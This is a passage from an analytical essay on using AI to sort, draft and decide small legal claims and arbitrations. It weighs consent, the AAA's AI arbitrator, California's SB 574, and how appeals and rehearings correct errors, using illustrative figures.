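The Germanwings case illustrates the most serious objection to sorting. Someone has to judge whether a case's facts and law are simple before anyone has examined them properly. People in England and Wales bring a million and a half small money claims each year. A British judge who could imagine AI resolving many of them said that most are very simple, but "plenty are not". If the court uses the same system to sort cases and to draft rulings, the system will make both kinds of mistake in the same cases. If its draft gives the question of the late crew one sentence, it probably didn't flag that question as a reason to send the case elsewhere.

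Another objection to sorting cases by value is that small sums matter greatly to people with little money. *Vos: People with small claims want speed more than justice*, in Legal Futures, reports Vos's view that parties to large disputes may be prepared to invest time and money in a more just solution. But a tenant who can't rent another flat until her landlord returns a 500-euro deposit may have more at stake than a company suing for 50,000. This is a good objection, but it doesn't clearly favour human judges, because the tenant needs her money this month and a correct decision in two years may be of little use to her.

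Sorting cases could also create two tiers of justice. Poorer people are more likely to be in court over debts, deposits and benefits, which are numerous and similar, while richer people bring less routine disputes. AI could end up drafting decisions for the poor while judges write them for the rich, even if no one intended this. Defenders of AI drafting can reply that two tiers already exist, as the hurried review of debt cases in Los Angeles shows. If the drafts are as good as a good judge's work, the people who get them may even be better off than those who wait for a hearing.

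That reply is strong as long as the drafts stay good, but influential people will have little reason to care whether they do. A legislator whose own divorce and business disputes go to experienced judges won't notice if the small claims system gets worse after a cheap update. It is also somewhat insulting to learn that one's case wasn't worth a judge's attention, and a correct result may not change that.

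### Moving a case to a judge

These objections are easier to meet if sorting is provisional. A judge signs the ruling in either track, so moving a case "to a human" here means that she reads the papers and decides before any draft proposes a result to her. A court could require this whenever

- the outcome depends on whether a witness is telling the truth;
- the ruling could put someone in prison, remove them from their home or separate a parent and child;
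- the state is accusing or punishing someone;
- no higher court has settled a legal question that affects the result;
- a party asks for a departure from the usual rule, in whatever words;
- the system gives a different result when it runs the same file again.

None of these conditions depends on the sum in dispute. A large commercial claim that depends on two dates and a settled rule would go to AI-first drafting, and the £500 argument about the gearbox would go to a judge. This reduces the two-tier problem but doesn't remove it, because rich litigants can pay lawyers to find an unsettled question in almost any case. The court should therefore check for these conditions itself rather than rely on the parties to point them out. For example, a tenant who writes "I have nowhere to go" is asking the court to depart from the rule, even if she doesn't know the term "equity".

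Someone other than the drafting system has to check whether each case is simple. A clerk with a checklist could do this for most files in a few minutes, and a second model from another company might catch some of what the clerk misses. A few difficult cases will still be classed as simple, but the court can estimate how many. Each year it could pick 50 of its 1,000 "simple" cases at random and have judges decide them before seeing the drafts. If three turn out to be difficult, the best estimate is 6 per cent, or 60 of the 1,000 cases, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 per cent. A court that found a rate of 17 per cent would have to tighten its conditions for classing a case as simple.

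The transfer also must not require a fee, a lawyer or a form that only a lawyer would understand, and the wait for a judge can't be much longer than the wait for a draft. If the tenant has to wait eight months longer for a judge, she will take the draft, and the court will count her among the litigants who didn't want a judge.

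## Can consent or a human appeal justify AI decisions?

If the tenant accepts the AI draft because a judge would take eight months longer, the court can at least point out that she agreed to it. A procedure that would be wrong to impose can be acceptable if people agree to it. Arbitration depends on this. Two sides agree to let a private arbitrator settle their dispute, and courts enforce the ruling. Two building firms may pick a retired engineer who never studied law, and neither can complain afterwards that it was owed a judge. A court can't defend its rulings by pointing to agreement, because it binds people who never chose it.

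A different defence is that a machine may decide a case without a judge as long as the loser can appeal to a person, who makes the final decision.

### The AAA's AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit body that runs private dispute resolution, launched an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025 (announced in *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) called it the first tool from a major arbitral institution that generates awards. It handles two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide on documents alone. The law firm Akin's briefing *International Arbitration* (2026) reports that the developers trained it on more than 1,500 of the AAA's construction awards.

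Despite the name, a human signs the award. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the description on its website, a case goes like this:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The other side has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and a case that was already bound for AAA arbitration goes to an ordinary arbitrator.
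2. Each side sends in its arguments and documents. The AI summarises them, and the parties check and correct the summaries.
3. The AI picks a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. Either party can object, for example on grounds of bias.
4. The AI sets out the key issues, which the arbitrator can edit, and then analyses them, with the arbitrator commenting on the analyses.
5. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites it and signs, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

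According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, the parties never see the analyses or the draft award. They can correct the AI's account of their arguments, but not its analysis of those arguments.

This is AI-first drafting. By opting in, both sides consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. The arbitrator at least works through the issues one by one before she sees a finished ruling, which is better than seeing the result first. But the rules don't require her to record her own view before seeing the AI's, and her fee comes out of the $2,500, which won't pay for many hours of checking.

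The American Arbitration Association (AAA) claims savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time. It also told Akin that it expected cases to take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a much larger cut of 40 to 50 per cent. None of these figures seems to come from finished cases. The AAA's leaflet *AI Arbitrator* (2025) attributed almost the same savings to "early testing". *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, reports that the tool had not produced an award by March 2026, partly because both sides must agree to use it. In January the AAA's chief executive at the time had described a flood of requests to use the tool. Both accounts could be true, since one party can make a request but a case can't start until the other agrees.

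The AAA does not appear to have published a later count of awards, or any figure for how often its arbitrators change the drafts. The second figure would help show how much the arbitrators contribute.

### Vos on consent and legislation

The English judge Geoffrey Vos thinks machines will inevitably decide cases in some fields. In *AI in Arbitration*, a speech in June, Vos (2026) saw no great problem with parties to an arbitration choosing a machine to decide their dispute, since they can already choose the law and the procedure. He expected cost to persuade many of them to do so. But he opposed imposing such decisions on people in court, who might justly claim a human judge and even a human court of appeal.

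In August, Vos (2026) argued in *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* that the rule of law forbids machine-made judicial decisions without the parties' "fully informed consent". He also argued that consent is not sufficient in court. Even if both sides of an injury claim want a computer to assess the damages in minutes, he argued, the right to a human decision is so entrenched that only legislation can change it. This part of his argument doesn't depend on his doubts about whether a machine can be an "independent and impartial tribunal" under Article 6. He left open whether such legislation should keep a final appeal to a human judge in every case.

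Vos cited eBay as evidence that people already accept machine decisions. By his account, eBay decides 60 million disputes a year, 90 per cent of them without human intervention. This shows that people will tolerate automated decisions in disputes over online purchases. It is weaker evidence of informed consent, because buyers accept eBay's terms when they open an account, usually without reading them.

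Vos's conditions also have a gap, which he recognised. They cover decisions a machine makes but not decisions it assists with, and he called the line between the two his most difficult problem. He predicted that a judge given 1,000 machine recommendations will end up approving them, because of time and money. If so, a court that wanted to avoid asking for consent could have a judge sign everything. Anyone who thinks consent is necessary when no judge is involved should therefore also require it when a judge spends ninety seconds on each draft.

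### What agreement has to involve

Two construction firms with lawyers can knowingly take a risk on a new procedure. But nobody can yet give "fully informed" consent to the AAA's tool, because the parties can't find out how often it is wrong or how often the arbitrator notices its errors.

Standard-form contracts are a bigger problem. Suppose the airline's ticket conditions refer all claims to an AI arbitrator. The passenger ticks the box while booking a holiday, months before he has a dispute, and the alternative is not to fly. The airline takes part in hundreds of cases and learns how the system tends to treat late crews. It can keep the clause while the system favours airlines and drop it when that changes. According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the AAA expects to extend its tool to consumer and employment disputes,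 and workers' lawyers already think employment arbitration favours employers.

The AAA's rules let the responding party refuse after receiving the claim, though Quinn Emanuel notes that parties can also agree in advance. A legislature could recognize only consent given after the dispute arises. By then the passenger knows what he stands to lose, and he and the airline each need the other's consent.

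Requiring both parties' consent also gives the airline a veto. If the passenger wants his 400 euros this month and the airline would rather pay in two years, the airline can insist on a judge. A law could let the passenger choose for both of them, which may well be good policy. But the airline would then be bound without its consent, so the decisions would need another justification, such as their speed and accuracy.

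Agreement can also leave out the person most affected. In the relocation case, both parents might prefer a machine because it is quicker or neither trusts the local judge. Their daughter has not agreed to anything, and the court must do what is best for her.

### California's limit on consent

In September 2026 California limited what parties to an arbitration can agree to. The enacted text, as posted on the bill-tracking site GovBuddy in *SB 574* (2026), forbids arbitrators to delegate any part of their decision-making to generative AI. The law will probably take effect in January 2027. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026). Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) interprets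 an early version as keeping the AAA's tool out of California-based arbitrations entirely.

The final version's effect on the tool is less clear. The AAA maintains that a human always decides, so by its account the arbitrator delegates nothing. A critic could reply that an arbitrator who starts from the AI's preliminary decision has delegated the most important part.

The state has some right to interfere in arbitration, because its courts and officials enforce the awards. The ban seems well suited to ticket conditions and employment contracts, but it is hard to see whom it protects when two companies both want a quick, cheap decision. David Horton, a law professor, also told Bloomberg that a complete state ban on AI in arbitration might conflict with federal law.

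### Waiting for a judge, or paying for one

The tenant understands the choice, but her consent is doubtful because she can't wait for her deposit. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, told the California committee that people involved in a lawsuit are "under some level of relative coercion". It was talking about lawyers who enter clients' personal details into chatbots, but the remark applies to the tenant too.

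Hardship alone doesn't make agreement worthless. People accept jobs and medical treatment because they need them, and taking the quick option away from the tenant would hardly help her. But her case is awkward because the state offers the quick decision and also runs the slow queue, so a court could make AI decisions popular just by neglecting the alternative.

Waiting times for a human judge can help show whether litigants who choose AI want it. If AI handles 800 of a court's 1,000 small claims, the judges should have more time for the other 200, and those litigants should wait less. If they wait longer, the court has moved its judges elsewhere or stopped replacing them, and the number of people choosing AI is weak evidence of what they want.

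A government might also charge litigants who insist on a judge working without a draft. If a judge's time cost 120 euros an hour, spending an hour deciding a flight claim from scratch would cost 100 euros more than spending ten minutes deciding it from a draft, and the fee might cover that difference. Courts already charge fees, and a litigant who wants an hour on an easy claim is taking time from someone else in the queue. But 100 euros is a quarter of what the passenger is claiming and negligible for the airline, so the fee would sort litigants by wealth rather than by how much their case needs a judge. Fees can also stop people from claiming at all. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court struck down fees of up to £1,200 for employment claims, after the number of claims had fallen by about two-thirds.

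Whether any surcharge is acceptable depends on whether a human decision is a preference or a basic right. People can fairly pay extra for a preference, like a private room in hospital, but charging for a basic right is more like charging people to vote. Someone unsure which view is correct might accept a surcharge for flight claims, provided the court refunds it when the judge reaches a different result and waives it for people who can't pay. On either view, a surcharge is much harder to accept for the father in the relocation case, because he would be paying to have a person consider whether he keeps his Wednesdays with his daughter.

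### Who appeals?

People who use the AAA's tool get almost no appeal. Within ten business days they can ask the arbitrator to fix clerical or calculation errors, but she may not reconsider the merits. Horton told Bloomberg that federal law lets courts overturn an award for reasons such as bias, misconduct or exceeding the arbitrator's powers, but that they generally can't examine the reasoning. He doubted that an invented citation would be enough by itself to overturn an award.

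One consumer accused an AAA arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his dispute with the games company Valve, but a federal court dismissed the case in December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award for over-reliance on AI, but it also raises the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when there are no glaring mistakes. Parties who distrust the process can agree at the start that the award will be only advisory, which seems a sensible way to try it.

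Courts normally allow real appeals, but the losing party has to bring them. Suppose a passenger loses a 400-euro claim against an airline. An appeal would cost him 150 euros that he won't get back, and he thinks he has a one-in-three chance of winning. That chance is worth about 133 euros, so he does better to give up, even if the ruling was wrong. An airline with the same costs and odds would also lose money on average by appealing a single case, but it may appeal anyway to avoid a ruling that other passengers could use.

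Appeal courts also defer to the trial judge who saw the witnesses. If software decides first, there is no such judge, so the legislature would have to tell appeal judges not to defer. Otherwise, in the relocation case, they would ask only whether a reasonable court could have allowed the move. A reasonable court could have, so the software's decision would stand, and no person would have decided what was best for the girl.

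This example uses invented figures to show how many errors appeals can miss. Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 small claims without a judge and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. The table compares an ordinary appeal, which costs money and defers to the first decision, with a free rehearing, in which a judge decides the case afresh and is right 95 per cent of the time.

| | Ordinary appeal | Free rehearing |
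|---|---|---|
| Wrongful losers who ask (of 500) | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong decisions corrected | 30 | 190 |
| Rightful losers who ask (of 9,500) | 200 | 1,000 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 2 | 50 |
| Wrong decisions that remain | 472 | 360 |

The share of mistakes that an appeal corrects is

share of wrongful losers who ask × share of those who succeed,

which here is 0.10 × 0.60, or 6 per cent. Making the appeal judges perfect would raise this only to 10 per cent, because 450 of the 500 people never ask. The court would meanwhile have a flattering statistic to publish, since judges overturned only 32 of 10,000 decisions.

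Appeals can even make an impartial system one-sided. Suppose 250 of the mistakes go against passengers and 250 go against airlines. If airlines appeal against all 250 of theirs, only 10 passengers appeal, and the same 60 per cent of appeals succeed, 244 mistakes against passengers and 100 against airlines will remain.

### A rehearing on request

A full rehearing does better because it is free and the judge owes no deference to the machine. Some American courts already use a version of this for modest civil claims. A human arbitrator decides first, and either side can reject the result and have a trial, though a side that does no better at the trial may have to pay costs. Estonia's payment order procedure works similarly, in that an objection takes a claim out of the fast track.

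In the example, 1,200 people ask for a rehearing. At an hour each, the rehearings take 1,200 hours of judges' time, compared with 10,000 if judges decided every case. The saving shrinks as more losing parties ask, and it could disappear if companies asked every time to wear their opponents down. A court could discourage that by making the airline pay the 400 euros at once and reclaim the money if it wins the rehearing. The judge should also decide before reading the machine's ruling, or the rehearing will turn into a review of a draft.

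The option of a rehearing also makes consent better informed, because a passenger who reads the AI's ruling and accepts it knows far more than one who ticked a box before his flight. But failing to respond is not the same as accepting, since some losing parties won't understand the letter and some won't open it. Vos observed that people need days or months to come to terms with an unwelcome outcome, however fast the machine produced it, which is a reason to set a long deadline for requesting a rehearing. A tenant who wins wants a short deadline, because she can't be sure of keeping her deposit until it passes.

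### Before or after the ruling issues

When a judge approves each draft before it issues, every litigant gets some human attention, whereas an appeal or a rehearing gives it only to those who ask. Approval can therefore correct more errors even if each review is much less thorough. In the earlier invented example, judges who hurried through the drafts still caught 20 per cent of the wrong rulings, more than three times the share that the ordinary appeal corrects here. The free rehearing corrects 38 per cent, which is more than hurried approval but less than the 60 per cent that careful judges caught.

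A judge at a rehearing is better placed to catch mistakes than one who approves drafts, because she can form her own view without a suggested answer in front of her, and a party has told her what is wrong with the ruling. Consent doesn't catch mistakes. It affects only who can fairly complain about them, so a court that relies on consent still needs another way to find out how often its system is wrong.

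Timing matters most when a ruling could do irreversible harm, as in the relocation case. The court could suspend every such ruling until the deadline for requesting a rehearing has passed. But nearly every parent who loses would presumably request one, so a judge would hear almost all these cases from the beginning, and the AI's decision would mainly add a step.
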